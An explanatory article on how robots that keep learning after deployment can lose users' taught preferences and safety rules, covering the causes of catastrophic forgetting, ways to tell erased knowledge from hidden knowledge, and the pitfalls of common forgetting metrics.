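# Catastrophic forgetting of learned user preferences in lifelong robot learning

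## What does it mean for a robot to forget a preference?

In machine learning, catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of previously learned behaviour caused by training on something new. A robot that keeps learning after it enters a home can lose both its skills and what its users taught it about how they want it to behave.

Suppose a family teaches its household robot to put mugs down with the handle facing outward, because the grandmother has a stiff hand, and to slow down near people. The robot does both for weeks. The family then trains it on recorded demonstrations of loading the dishwasher, and it learns the new task. The next morning, it puts a mug on the shelf with the handle against the wall and passes the toddler at full speed. A test that only counts finished tasks would not detect a problem, because the mug still reached the shelf.

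The new training changed the robot's *policy*, the learned function that turns sensor input and any instruction into actions. Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation*, similarly describes a robot's skills as programs that process sensory input and produce motor commands for some purpose. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. In the design used in *VLA-Forget* (2026), a visual encoder processes the image, a small connecting network converts the result into a form the language model can use, and the language model outputs the movement as a sequence of discrete action codes.

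*Fine-tuning* means training such a network further on new data. *Lifelong learning* means continuing to learn after deployment, one task or one batch of feedback after another, as the household robot does. Researchers usually use the phrase to refer to learning tasks. Zhu's lifelong learner, for example, imitates many tasks in sequence, and his dissertation leaves personalised robots to future work. Most published experiments on forgetting in robots likewise measure lost skills rather than lost preferences.

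Some robots also have a *reward model*, a learned function that scores behaviour by how well it matches what the user wants. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses a neural network that gives each state *s* a score r(s). The reward for a whole movement ξ is the sum of the scores along it, R(ξ) = Σ r(s), and the robot searches for a movement with a high total.

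### A preference is not a task

A preference is a user's requirement on how a task is done, one that leaves the task's goal unchanged. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for personalised manipulation, requires the robot to choose, from the movements that would complete the task, one that also suits the user. It scores task completion and preference satisfaction separately. One VLA tested on it, π0.5, completed 100% of the tasks that carried a preference about how to execute a skill, but scored 25% for satisfying the preference. The preference was in the prompt, but the model did the task its usual way. This was not forgetting, because π0.5 had never been trained on those preferences.

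Li and colleagues sort their 37 preferences by the part of the behaviour that each one constrains, and use a mug to illustrate all three groups:

- *Motion preferences* concern how the arm moves. The robot puts the mug on the table but keeps itself and the mug away from a particular area. "Slow down" is also on the list.
- *Skill preferences* concern how the robot executes one skill, such as turning the mug so that the handle faces outward, or pushing an object instead of lifting it.
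- *User-profile preferences* concern which object or place the robot chooses. For someone who likes to protect table surfaces, the mug goes on a coaster.

The family's rule about handles is a skill preference. Their rule about slowing down is a motion preference that applies only near people. It is also a safety rule, so forgetting it is much worse than turning a mug the wrong way.

In the user-profile group, whether something is a goal or a preference depends on the wording of the instruction. If the instruction is "put the mug on the table", using the coaster is a preference, but if the instruction names the coaster, a robot that leaves it out has failed the task. Li and colleagues deal with this by wording the task loosely enough to cover both outcomes. The choice of wording matters when counting losses, because the same missing behaviour can count as a forgotten skill or a forgotten preference.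 Their list also leaves out wishes that nobody can put into words or that a simulator cannot score automatically, and real households surely have many of these.

### How robots learn preferences

Showing a robot arm the ideal movement is hard because the user has to get all of its many joints right at every moment. In early work at Cornell University, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues therefore asked users only for a movement slightly better than the one the robot had proposed (*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, 2013). The user could pick a better option from a ranked list, or take hold of the arm and shift one point along its path.

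The algorithm scored movements with a simple function, s(x, y; w) = w · φ(x, y), where *x* is the situation, *y* is a proposed movement, φ is a list of measurements (how far the object tilts, how close it comes to other objects) and *w* is the weight on each measurement. When the user supplied an improved movement ȳ, the algorithm added φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y) to the weights, which raised the score of movements like the correction. The first tests covered 16 grocery checkout tasks, with preferences such as keeping a knife away from people. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) added 35 household tasks and let users drag points on a screen. Users could train the robot in a few minutes with a few corrections.

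Both papers judge the robot by its average regret, which is the gap between the movement it chose and the best one available, averaged over every round so far. This measure suits a study of learning but is a weak check on memory, because each round is scored only once, when it happens. If the robot later forgets what it learned about knives and no later round involves a knife, the forgetting does not affect its average regret.

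Mehta and Losey illustrate the main kinds of teaching with a robot that attaches a chair leg. A person can guide the arm through the whole job (a demonstration), push it when the angle is wrong (a correction), or watch several attempts and rank them (a comparison). Confusingly, they and many others call the ranking itself a "preference". The ranking is evidence of what the user requires, and that requirement is what a robot can forget.

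Each way of teaching a robot has drawbacks. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, argues that people often give poor demonstrations because remote control is awkward and robot arms have many joints, while comparisons are more reliable but each provides little information. *TacStyle* (2026) gives a similar account and adds language as a more intuitive option, since the user can simply tell the robot what they prefer. Robots can also learn from signals that nobody intended as teaching. *PARAssist* (2026) covers an earlier system that inferred a person's preferred order of steps by watching them do their share of making a pizza.

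The timing of a correction can reveal a person's preferences, as can the corrected movement. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned each of 876 corrections from 120 people into a set of comparisons. The corrected movement ranks above the one the robot had planned. One version of the method also assumes that the person saw the robot's behaviour getting steadily worse until they intervened, so earlier moments rank above later ones. Models that used both the corrected movement and the timing did well at inferring the person's goal and forecasting corrections, including for people outside the training data.

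### Where a robot keeps a preference

A robot that lowers its voice in a noisy room is reacting to the room. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Personalisation* that this sort of adaptation needs no lasting record of the person, so there is nothing to forget. A preference, however, must be stored between uses. Current designs offer five places to store it, and each can lose it in a different way.

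**Shared weights.** Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulate a robot that several scripted users correct in turn. After every session of 10 attempts, the program fine-tunes the policy for 200 training steps. Each user has a preferred gap in a wall for the robot to pass through and a preferred spot for it to drop the object, and one of them also wants it to move slowly. One small network stores all these preferences, and its weights aren't labelled by user, so later training can change weights that an older preference depends on. In a VLA, a preference may not be stored in a single place. *VLA-Forget* traces unwanted behaviour to three linked sources: the visual encoder, the connecting network and the language model that produces the actions. If wanted behaviour is spread out in the same way, damage to any of the three could make the robot turn the mug's handle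 back to the wall.

**A reward model** also consists of weights, which new feedback changes. In the Cornell scoring function, repeated dishwasher corrections that favour brisk, direct movement would reduce any weight that slow movement had gained, unless the measurements in φ separate "near a person" from everything else. Even if the reward model still scores slow movement highly, the policy can stop producing it when someone fine-tunes the policy directly on dishwasher demonstrations.

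An **adapter** is a small set of weights added for one task or user while the main network stays frozen. Pathak and Krishna test a version with one adapter per person. Dishwasher training cannot change the grandmother's adapter if it updates only other weights. The robot loses her preference if someone retrains or deletes her adapter, if the robot loads another person's by mistake, or perhaps if an update changes the main network.

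A *preference memory* is a record of the user's preferences that the robot keeps outside the network and consults when it acts. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) formalises the idea with two quantities: what the user wants at a given time, which the system never sees, and the system's written estimate of it. Fine-tuning does not alter the estimate, but mistakes in maintaining the record do. In the sandwich-making experiment of *CarryOn* (2026), on a real robot, the system dispatched 24 of 24 subtasks correctly when it had to carry preferences over from one conversation to another, and 20 of 24 after the preferences changed. The sample is small, but it tests preferences and not just skills, and the mistakes came with revising the record. Even an accurate record cannot prevent the loss of a skill, so a robot may retrieve "handle outward" correctly but no longer be able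 to turn a mug.

**The prompt.** Li and colleagues add the preference to the instruction, after the task. It lasts only as long as a person or program keeps including it. The network also has to act on it, and π0.5 shows that a policy can receive the full preference and still fail to do so. Fine-tuning on instructions that never mention preferences could plausibly make this worse.

### What looks like forgetting and isn't

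If the mug's handle faces the wall, the simplest explanation is that the robot never learned the preference. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) treats two questions separately: whether a system can learn a preference from demonstrations, and whether it can then plan with it.

Pathak and Krishna's set-up suggests one way that a lesson might fail to take. Some of their users grab the controls outright, while others only nudge the robot. For a nudge, the action that goes into the training data is

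a = (1 − α) · a_robot + α · a_user,

where α is how far the person moves the robot toward their own choice. At α = 0.3, the recorded "correction" is 70% what the robot was going to do anyway. A family that has nudged the mug round a few times may have taught the robot less than they think. And if mugs happened to arrive handle-first from the old drying rack, the robot could have looked obedient without having learned anything. So a claim of forgetting needs a measurement from before the dishwasher training, under the same conditions, that shows the robot honouring the preference.

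The user may also have changed their mind, which researchers call *preference drift*. If the grandmother now wants the handles inward, the robot is right to drop the old habit. Feedback does not always make such a change clear because, as Andriella and colleagues note, people contradict themselves as well as change over time. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), which is about software agents rather than robots, adds that a system must distinguish a passing wish from a lasting one.

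People may also remove a preference deliberately, because a user has moved out, withdrawn consent or taught the robot something harmful. Andriella and colleagues include an end-of-life phase in their account of how personalisation should run. *VLA-Forget* and *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) both present methods that alter a VLA's weights to remove chosen behaviour while trying to preserve the rest. Deliberate removal differs from catastrophic forgetting because someone chooses what the robot loses, and can check afterwards that it is gone.

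Deliberately removing one person's influence from a robot can be difficult. Pathak and Krishna aim for the robot that would exist if that person had never taken part, which they can compute because their users are scripts. When users took over the controls, repeating everyone else's training sessions in the original order matched that robot to within the randomness of training. When users moved the robot only 20 to 60% of the way toward their choice, the same method fell short, because the other people's corrections already contained some of the removed person's habits.

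Habits can fade without any removal procedure. In a simple simulation of user preferences, training continued without one user, and a habit that all the remaining users opposed shrank to 15% of its initial size. It shrank no further because the program kept reusing the absent user's stored corrections. When those were deleted, it fell to 2%. The fading is welcome if the absent user has moved out, but a user who returns from a month in hospital expecting to find the robot as she left it would call it forgetting. The result may not apply to the dishwasher case, though, because the remaining users in the simulation were training the robot to do the opposite, and nobody in the dishwasher case objects to outward handles.

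## Why does learning something new erase what was learned before?

A neural network can forget what it learned earlier even when nothing in the new training contradicts it. The psychologists McCloskey and Cohen showed this in 1989 with simple arithmetic. They trained a small network on 17 sums that involve adding one until it got all of them right, and then on 17 sums that involve adding two. The two sets were compatible, since 2 + 4 = 6 doesn't contradict 1 + 4 = 5. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the twos. It was 1% after ten rounds and zero by round 15.

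People forget too, but more gradually. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood asked volunteers to learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the old pairs slowly. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar exercise, it forgot the old pairs abruptly. In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) also found that networks rapidly forgot well-learned material as they learned new material.

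French treats catastrophic forgetting as an extreme case of an older problem, the trade-off between *stability* (keeping old behaviour) and *plasticity* (learning new behaviour). A lookup table is perfectly stable, but it can't handle anything that isn't in it. A network can handle new cases because they use many of the same weights as the old ones. A robot that learned "handle outward" on one mug can apply it to a mug it has never seen only if both mugs use shared weights, and later training can disrupt those weights. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely unable to learn continually.

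### How training overwrites a lesson

Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. *Gradient descent* works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For weights w and step size η, one step is

w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where ∇L(w), the gradient, lists the slope of the loss for each weight. *Sequential fine-tuning* means training one network on one task or batch of feedback after another, without returning to earlier data. The loss then covers only the latest batch. When the family trains its robot on the dishwasher, no term in the loss refers to mug handles, so any weight that both behaviours use goes wherever the dishwasher data push it.

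A reward model with two weights is enough to show why learning something new erases what was learned before. It scores behaviour as w · x, where x = (speed, nearness to a person) and each input is 0 or 1.

In the first lesson, the family teaches the model that moving fast near a person is bad. The input is x = (1, 1) and the target score y is −1. With the loss ½(w · x − y)², the gradient is (w · x − y)x. At zero weights this equals (1, 1), so gradient descent lowers both weights at the same rate until their sum reaches −1, which gives w = (−0.5, −0.5). One example can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of nearness, so training assigns half the penalty to each.

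In the second lesson, the family teaches the model that moving fast in an empty room is good. The input is x = (1, 0) and the target is +1. The model's score is −0.5, which is 1.5 too low. The nearness input is 0, so the gradient for its weight is also 0 and that weight doesn't change. The speed weight therefore rises by the full 1.5, from −0.5 to 1.

| Stage | Weights (speed, nearness) | Fast, near a person (target −1) | Fast, empty room (target +1) |
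|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After the first lesson | (−0.5, −0.5) | −1 | −0.5 |
| After the second lesson | (1, −0.5) | +0.5 | +1 |
| Weights that satisfy both lessons | (1, −2) | −1 | +1 |

Moving fast near a person now scores +0.5, although the second lesson had no people in it. The weights (1, −2) would have satisfied both lessons. Reaching them would have required lowering the nearness weight, but training on an example with nobody nearby doesn't change that weight.

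This model is too simple to control a robot because it gives speed the same weight everywhere. Even with the weights (1, −2), slow movement near a person would score −2, below the −1 for fast movement. Adding a third input, speed × nearness, fixes this but doesn't prevent forgetting. The first lesson sets all three weights to −1/3. The second raises the speed weight to 1, which raises the score for fast movement near a person from −1 to +1/3. Slow movement there scores −1/3, so a robot that follows the model will now speed past the toddler. The weights (1, 0, −2) would have satisfied both lessons and kept the robot slow near people.

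For a network of any size, a small training step on new data changes the loss on old data by approximately −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new, where η is the learning rate. If the gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the old loss rises. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) sums these dot products over all later training and shows that a positive total lowers an upper bound on forgetting.

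Large networks aren't given inputs such as "speed" and "nearness" and have to build these features internally. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) treat each feature as a direction in the activity of one layer, which later layers use as input. In their simplified model, a feature that the new task never activates receives no gradient and stays intact, as the nearness weight did. Forgetting is worst in this model when both tasks use a feature strongly but with opposite effects, as with speed in the two lessons. They also point out that weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, can weaken features that the new task doesn't use. Their test on a practical network used image recognition, not robot skills or preferences.

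### Interference and true conflict

The two lessons about speed interfere with each other, but they don't conflict, because one set of weights satisfies both. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study this situation mathematically. They train a linear model on each task in turn until it fits that task perfectly, and they assume that some set of weights would fit all the tasks. For a task with one example, their update is

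w_new = w_old + (y − w_old · x) x / ‖x‖²,

which produces the numbers in the table. Each lesson allows a whole line of acceptable weights, and training moves to the nearest point on the new line, which is usually off the old one.

The amount that the model forgets depends on the angle θ between the inputs. For two tasks seen once each, worst-case forgetting is proportional to cos²θ(1 − cos²θ). This is zero when the inputs point in the same direction or are at right angles, and highest at 45°, the angle between the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0). In this model, a robot can therefore forget most when lessons overlap a good deal without matching, as "move quickly" and "not when the toddler is there" do.

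Repeating both lessons gradually reverses the forgetting. After a second pass, fast movement near a person scores −0.25, and after a third it scores −0.625. Each pass halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (1, −2). Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting approaches zero whenever compatible tasks repeat in a fixed cycle. They also show that if each task in a long series appears only once, forgetting can come arbitrarily close to total in the worst case, even though one set of weights would fit every task.

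In a true conflict, no weights can satisfy both preferences. Suppose the grandmother wants the robot to slow down in the hallway when she is there, and her grandson wants it to hurry past him. If the model cannot tell who is asking, both requests have the input (1, 1), but one has a target of −1 and the other a target of +1. If the family trains the model on one request after the other, the model will follow the later one, and better protection for old weights would only make it favor the earlier one instead. If they train it on both together, the score settles at 0, which suits neither person.

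No single set of weights can satisfy both people unless the model's input identifies the user. With one extra input that is 1 for the grandmother and another that is 1 for the grandson, the weights (0, 0, −1, 1) satisfy both, but sequential training still doesn't find them. When his lesson follows hers, it moves her score from −1 to about +0.11, because it also changes the speed and nearness weights that her lesson relied on. McCloskey and Cohen's word-pair experiment had the same structure. Each syllable had two correct answers, and an extra input showed which list was in use, but the network still lost the first list.

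### Why preferences may be easier to lose than skills

This claim rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. A robot might learn to grasp from thousands of demonstrations but learn about the mug's handle from only four nudges. So few examples leave it unclear what the user meant, just as the first speed lesson left it unclear whether speed or nearness was the problem. Training may then store much of the preference in weights that have little to do with it and that later tasks are likely to change.

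Large-scale pretraining may not help as much with preferences as it does with skills. French describes a 1993 result by McRae and Hetherington, who found that catastrophic interference disappeared when they first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain. New examples then resembled what the network had already learned and disrupted little of it. Grasping probably has similar regularities, but one grandmother's rule about handles is specific to her, and no general dataset would contain it.

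Training on new tasks is also less likely to reinforce a user's preferences than basic skills. Almost every new household task involves grasping, so its training data help maintain that skill. But a preference about which way mug handles face has no effect on whether the robot gets a plate into the dishwasher rack. Masip and colleagues note that training does not encourage a network to preserve features that are uninformative for the new task. If the training signal measures only task success, a policy that has lost the preference does as well as one that has kept it.

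New data may also unintentionally demonstrate a different style. The person who records the dishwasher demonstrations may move briskly and put cups down any way round. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in language models in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small models on an artificial grammar that gives several equally valid ways to write each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of these, typically half. The training did not penalise the missing forms, but their share of the models' output fell from about one half to nearly zero. If the grandmother's way of putting down a mug is like the missing forms, other people's demonstrations could displace it even if no example marks it as wrong.

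The analogy is limited because the grammar models had no cue that called for the missing forms, whereas a robot may have the preference in its prompt. Evidence about broader behaviour also comes from language models. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that they behaved less safely after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, and attributes this to catastrophic forgetting.

However, a narrow preference may depend on only a few features, and it should survive if the new task uses none of them. None of these studies taught a robot a skill and a preference with the same number of examples and then compared how well each survived the same new training.

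### Erased, or present but no longer expressed

If the robot starts putting the mug down with its handle against the wall, the preference may be gone from its weights, or it may still be there but no longer affect the robot's movements. Luo and colleagues found both in their models, at different stages of fine-tuning. The models stopped producing the missing forms early on. But when those forms appeared in the input, the models still treated them as equivalent to the others and used them to predict what came next. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

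A model can retain knowledge that has no effect on its answers. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled those in only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined. The fine-tuning included none of the old facts, so the recovery must have drawn on knowledge that had survived the collapse. Early fine-tuning had shifted the internal representations of all the old facts in a common direction, towards the new answers, and subtracting this shift removed the collapse. Separate changes to individual facts built up more slowly and caused the lasting loss. Dishwasher training might similarly push all of a robot's movements towards a brisk style and hide a preference for slowness without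 erasing it, but Palit and colleagues tested only factual recall.

Relearning speed is the oldest way to tell the two apart. Hetherington and Seidenberg adapted it from Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century studies of human memory. They retrained a network on the old material and measured the *savings*, which can be written as

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps to learn the first time).

Savings near 1 mean that the network kept most of the knowledge, and savings near 0 suggest that it is learning from scratch. French reports that networks that appeared to have forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly, although later work found cases where they did not. He describes the same test on rats. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8 seconds, took as long to switch back to 40 as they had taken to switch from 40 to 8. Rats that had learned both intervals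 together could switch between them rapidly.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps on a new one. Retraining on half of the old data restored accuracy to nearly 100%, or to 96% if they waited until the end of the new task. Huihan Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* that large pretrained VLAs in robots can also regain lost skills in a small fraction of the original training steps, but that result concerns skills, not preferences.

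To apply this test to the mug, the family or the manufacturer would retrain a copy of the robot's policy on the original handle corrections and count the training steps. Comparing that count with the number of steps the robot first needed could mislead, because a robot that has learned many tasks may pick up any new habit faster. A fairer baseline is a second robot with the same later training that never learned about handles. If the original robot relearns the preference much faster than the second robot learns it, the original retained part of the preference.

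Slow relearning doesn't prove that training erased the earlier knowledge, even though quick relearning is good evidence that it survived. In the two-weight example, a trace of the first lesson survives because the nearness weight still holds the −0.5 from that lesson. But the score for moving fast near a person is now 1.5 away from its target, compared with 1 before any training, so with the same step size, relearning the lesson would take longer than learning it did.

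Researchers can also examine a network with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read specific information from the network's internal activity. In *Lost or Hidden?*, a 2026 study of image classifiers, a linear correction to this activity restored most of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap suggested some real damage. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) repeats a warning from van de Ven and colleagues that a successful probe doesn't by itself show that meaningful knowledge of the task remains. For example, a probe might find the direction of the mug's handle in the robot's visual features. This would show that the robot can see the handle, but not whether it knows which way the grandmother wants it to point.

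Hidden knowledge also complicates deliberate removal. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested methods for making image classifiers forget a chosen class. Several methods reduced accuracy on that class to zero, but a linear probe could still identify the class from the network's internal activity. A former user who wants a robot to delete what it learned about her habits therefore can't assume the knowledge is gone because the robot has stopped acting on it.

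## How is forgetting measured, and what do the usual scores miss?

Most robot studies measure forgetting from behaviour alone, although relearning tests and probes show what survives inside a network. Researchers train the robot on one task after another, and after each stage they test it on every task it has learned so far. They record the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each stage. If success falls from left to right along a row, the robot is forgetting that task.

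*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the version of this protocol that later studies of robot arms have borrowed. It has 130 simulated tasks. Three suites of 10 tasks each vary one thing: where the objects are, which object to move, or what to do with it. The other 100 tasks mix all three. Ten of these are longer and test lifelong learning, and the other 90 provide pretraining data.

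People recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by remote control. The robot trains on one task's demonstrations for 50 passes, called epochs, and makes 20 test attempts every five epochs. The researchers keep the version that did best, test it 20 times on each earlier task, and move on to the next task. The robot then loses access to the old demonstrations, except any that its learning method stores.

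The simulator ends an attempt and counts it as a success once all of the task's conditions hold, such as "the drawer is open" and "the bowl is in the drawer". A condition such as "the mug is on the shelf" holds whichever way the handle points, so the protocol measures whether the robot has forgotten a skill but not whether it has forgotten a user's preference.

### Several scores from one table

Suppose a robot learns three tasks and produces these success rates:

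| | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Task 2 | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Task 3 | – | – | 0.9 |

Write c_kt for success on task k after stage t, so that c_kk is success on a task just after the robot learned it. (Liu and colleagues put the two indices in the other order.) The most common measure of forgetting is *negative backward transfer* (NBT), the average fall in performance on earlier tasks after later training. For task k out of K tasks,

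NBT_k = (1 / (K − k)) · Σ (c_kk − c_kt), summed over the later stages t = k + 1, …, K.

Task 1 was 0.3 below its starting level after task 2 and 0.6 below it after task 3, so NBT_1 = 0.45. Task 2 fell by 0.1, so NBT_2 = 0.10. Task 3 has no later stage, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The mean is 0.275 if the last task is left out and 0.183 if it counts as zero. With ten tasks, counting the last one as zero lowers the mean by a tenth. Liu and colleagues divide by the full number of tasks without explaining how they treat the last one, so papers that use the formula should state their convention.

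"Average success rate" is ambiguous too. It can mean success on all tasks at the end of training or success on each task just after the robot learned it. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports an average success rate of 0.851 and an NBT of 0.766 for one test of GR00T, a large VLA. A robot that lost so much could hardly have finished at 0.851, so the average seems to measure success just after learning each task. A smaller policy in the same study has an average of 0.753 and an NBT of 0.779. A policy can't lose more success than it had, so its NBT probably leaves out the last task while its average includes it.

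Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, use a third variant. They trained real robot arms on ten tasks and reported backward transfer, which compares only the final stage with each task's starting level and reverses the sign, so that negative values mean forgetting. The table above gives all of these results:

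| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average success at the end | (0.3 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3 | 0.633 |
| Average success just after learning | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 | 0.867 |
| NBT, last task left out | (0.45 + 0.10) / 2 | 0.275 |
| NBT, last task counted as zero | (0.45 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 | 0.183 |
| Backward transfer at the end | ((0.3 − 0.9) + (0.7 − 0.8)) / 2 | −0.35 |

*Forward transfer*, how well the robot learns new tasks, also has two meanings. Zhu and colleagues take the robot's success on a new task and subtract the success of a robot trained on that task alone, so a positive value means that earlier tasks helped. Liu and colleagues average the 11 test results from epochs 0 to 50, holding the score at its best value once the robot reaches it. If a robot scores 0, then 0.4, then 0.8 from epoch 10 onwards, its forward transfer is (0 + 0.4 + 9 × 0.8) / 11 = 0.69. This average measures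 how fast the robot learned, whether or not earlier tasks affected its learning.

Zhu and colleagues also give partial credit. Hanging up a cup earns up to four points, starting with finding and grasping it. Some of their penalties resemble preferences. The robot loses half a point for crushing a box while putting a can inside it, and a full point for picking up the persimmon before the banana. But these deductions go into the same total as progress on the task, so a robot that picks up the fruit in the wrong order and a robot that never gets the last fruit into the basket both score five of the six points, or 83%.

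### Scoring the preference

Li and colleagues give every attempt a separate label for how well the robot honoured the preference. The label d can be 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1. For a motion preference, it comes from measurements such as the arm's distance from an object it should avoid. For a skill preference, a vision-language model also checks images, for instance to see whether the robot held a mug by its handle. For a user-profile preference, the program records which objects the robot moved. *Preference satisfaction* over N attempts is then

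SA = (1/N) · Σ (success × d),

where success is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't.

A failed attempt scores zero even if the robot was following the user's preference when it failed. Suppose a user wants mugs shelved with their handles facing outward. One robot drops half the mugs but turns the handles outward on all the rest. Another shelves every mug but turns only half the handles outward. Both have a satisfaction score of 0.5, although the first needs practice at gripping and the second has partly forgotten the preference.

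Dividing satisfaction by the success rate gives the average label among completed attempts, which is 1 for the first robot and 0.5 for the second. The separation is only approximate because completed attempts aren't a random sample. If turning a mug makes the robot more likely to drop it, attempts in which it tried to honour the preference are more likely to be left out of the average.

Dividing satisfaction by success doesn't help when the preference determines which object is correct. On user-profile preferences, π0.5 scored 19% on both success and satisfaction, because choosing the wrong object in these tests usually meant failing the task. The ratio is therefore 1, as if the model had always respected the user's profile.

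A robot can ignore a preference and still score above zero. π0.5 scored 25% on skill preferences it had never learned, so a robot that falls from 90% to 25% may have lost everything it was taught. Coarse labels can also hide gradual loss. If any speed below some limit earns full marks, a robot can speed up a little after each round of training and keep a perfect score until it crosses the limit.

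### Scoring a safety rule

Researchers often express a safety constraint as a limit on behaviour and count violations as cost. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, did this for simulated robots that learn by trial and error from a reward. Two walking robots had a speed limit, and a robot arm had to avoid tipping over a coffee mug while it worked. The robots returned to some tasks after training on others, which made it possible to compare performance before and after the gap:

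forgetting = r_end − r_return

normalised forgetting = (r_end − r_return) / |r_end − r_start|

Here r_start is the reward when the robot began the task, r_end is the reward when it last finished training on it, and r_return is the reward when it returned to it. Each is an average over 20 attempts. If the reward rose from 100 to 1,100 and was 850 on return, normalised forgetting is 250 / 1,000 = 0.25. For the robot arm, the researchers used success instead of reward. Total cost is the sum of violations during training on a task, divided by the number of visits to it.

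Neither number isolates forgetting of a safety rule. The walking robots earn more reward for moving faster, so one that remembered how to run but forgot the speed limit could return with a higher reward than before, giving it a negative forgetting score. Total cost would include the speeding, but it also includes violations from before the robot had learned the limit. A more direct measure would compare cost at the end of one visit with cost at the start of the next, with training switched off for both tests.

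Cost scores also depend on the unit used. A walking robot incurs a cost of 1 for each time step above the speed limit, whether it exceeds the limit slightly or runs at twice the permitted speed. The arm incurs a cost equal to the mug's tilt in degrees at every step. A mug that lies flat through a 500-step attempt therefore incurs a cost of 45,000, while one that falls over at the last step incurs 90, although a family would see one spilled coffee in either case.

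### When a low forgetting score is misleading

A robot can score well on forgetting because it learned little to begin with. Liu and colleagues tested *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its estimated importance for earlier tasks. With one of their networks on the ten long tasks, EWC had an NBT of 0.04, compared with 0.28 for ordinary sequential fine-tuning. But its forward transfer was 0.02, compared with 0.24, so the robot had barely learned the tasks. In an extreme case, one safety method that Coursey and colleagues tested on the robot arm had the lowest total cost and a normalised forgetting of −0.618, which looks like strong improvement, but it completed about 1% of its tasks.

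The opposite problem affects robots that learn well, because they have further to fall. GR00T's NBT of 0.766 comes from a test of *experience replay*, which mixes stored examples from earlier training into the training on new data. The researchers had stored only 10 recorded time steps per task, about 0.2% of the data. A small policy trained from scratch had an NBT of 0.339 in the same test, which suggests that it forgot less than half as much. But its average success just after learning was only 0.367, and both policies had lost nearly everything. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* therefore adds a normalised NBT, which divides each fall by the starting level:

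normalised NBT_k = (1 / (K − k)) · Σ (c_kk − c_kt) / c_kk.

Complete forgetting now scores 1 from any starting level. In the three-task example, the scores are 0.50 for task 1 and 0.125 for task 2. However, the correction is unreliable when the starting level is low. A robot that succeeds once in 20 attempts and later fails all 20 scores 1, although chance could easily explain the difference.

Chance matters at higher success rates as well. With 20 attempts per test, the fall from 0.8 to 0.7 in the example means 14 successes instead of 16. The standard error of that difference is about 0.14, so the fall could be noise.

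Choosing the best version of the robot by its test score can exaggerate later forgetting. If the robot's true success rate stays at 0.8 over five checks of 20 attempts each, the best of the five results will average about 0.9. With that result as the starting level, the robot will seem to have lost about 0.1 when it is tested again, even if it has forgotten nothing. Liu and colleagues' protocol has this bias because c_kk is the best of several test results, whereas each later score comes from a single test. Testing the chosen version again before any new training would remove the bias.

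Error bars can leave out the variation between training runs. Li and colleagues tested each of their fine-tuned models ten times, and one spread was as small as 0.37 percentage points. They explain that this reflects randomness in testing, not in training. A second training run on the same data could produce a robot that behaves differently. In the VLA study, one small policy averaged 54% success on the object suite, with a standard deviation of 27 points across training runs. Zhu and colleagues used a single random seed for their real robots, so their results don't show how much another run would differ.

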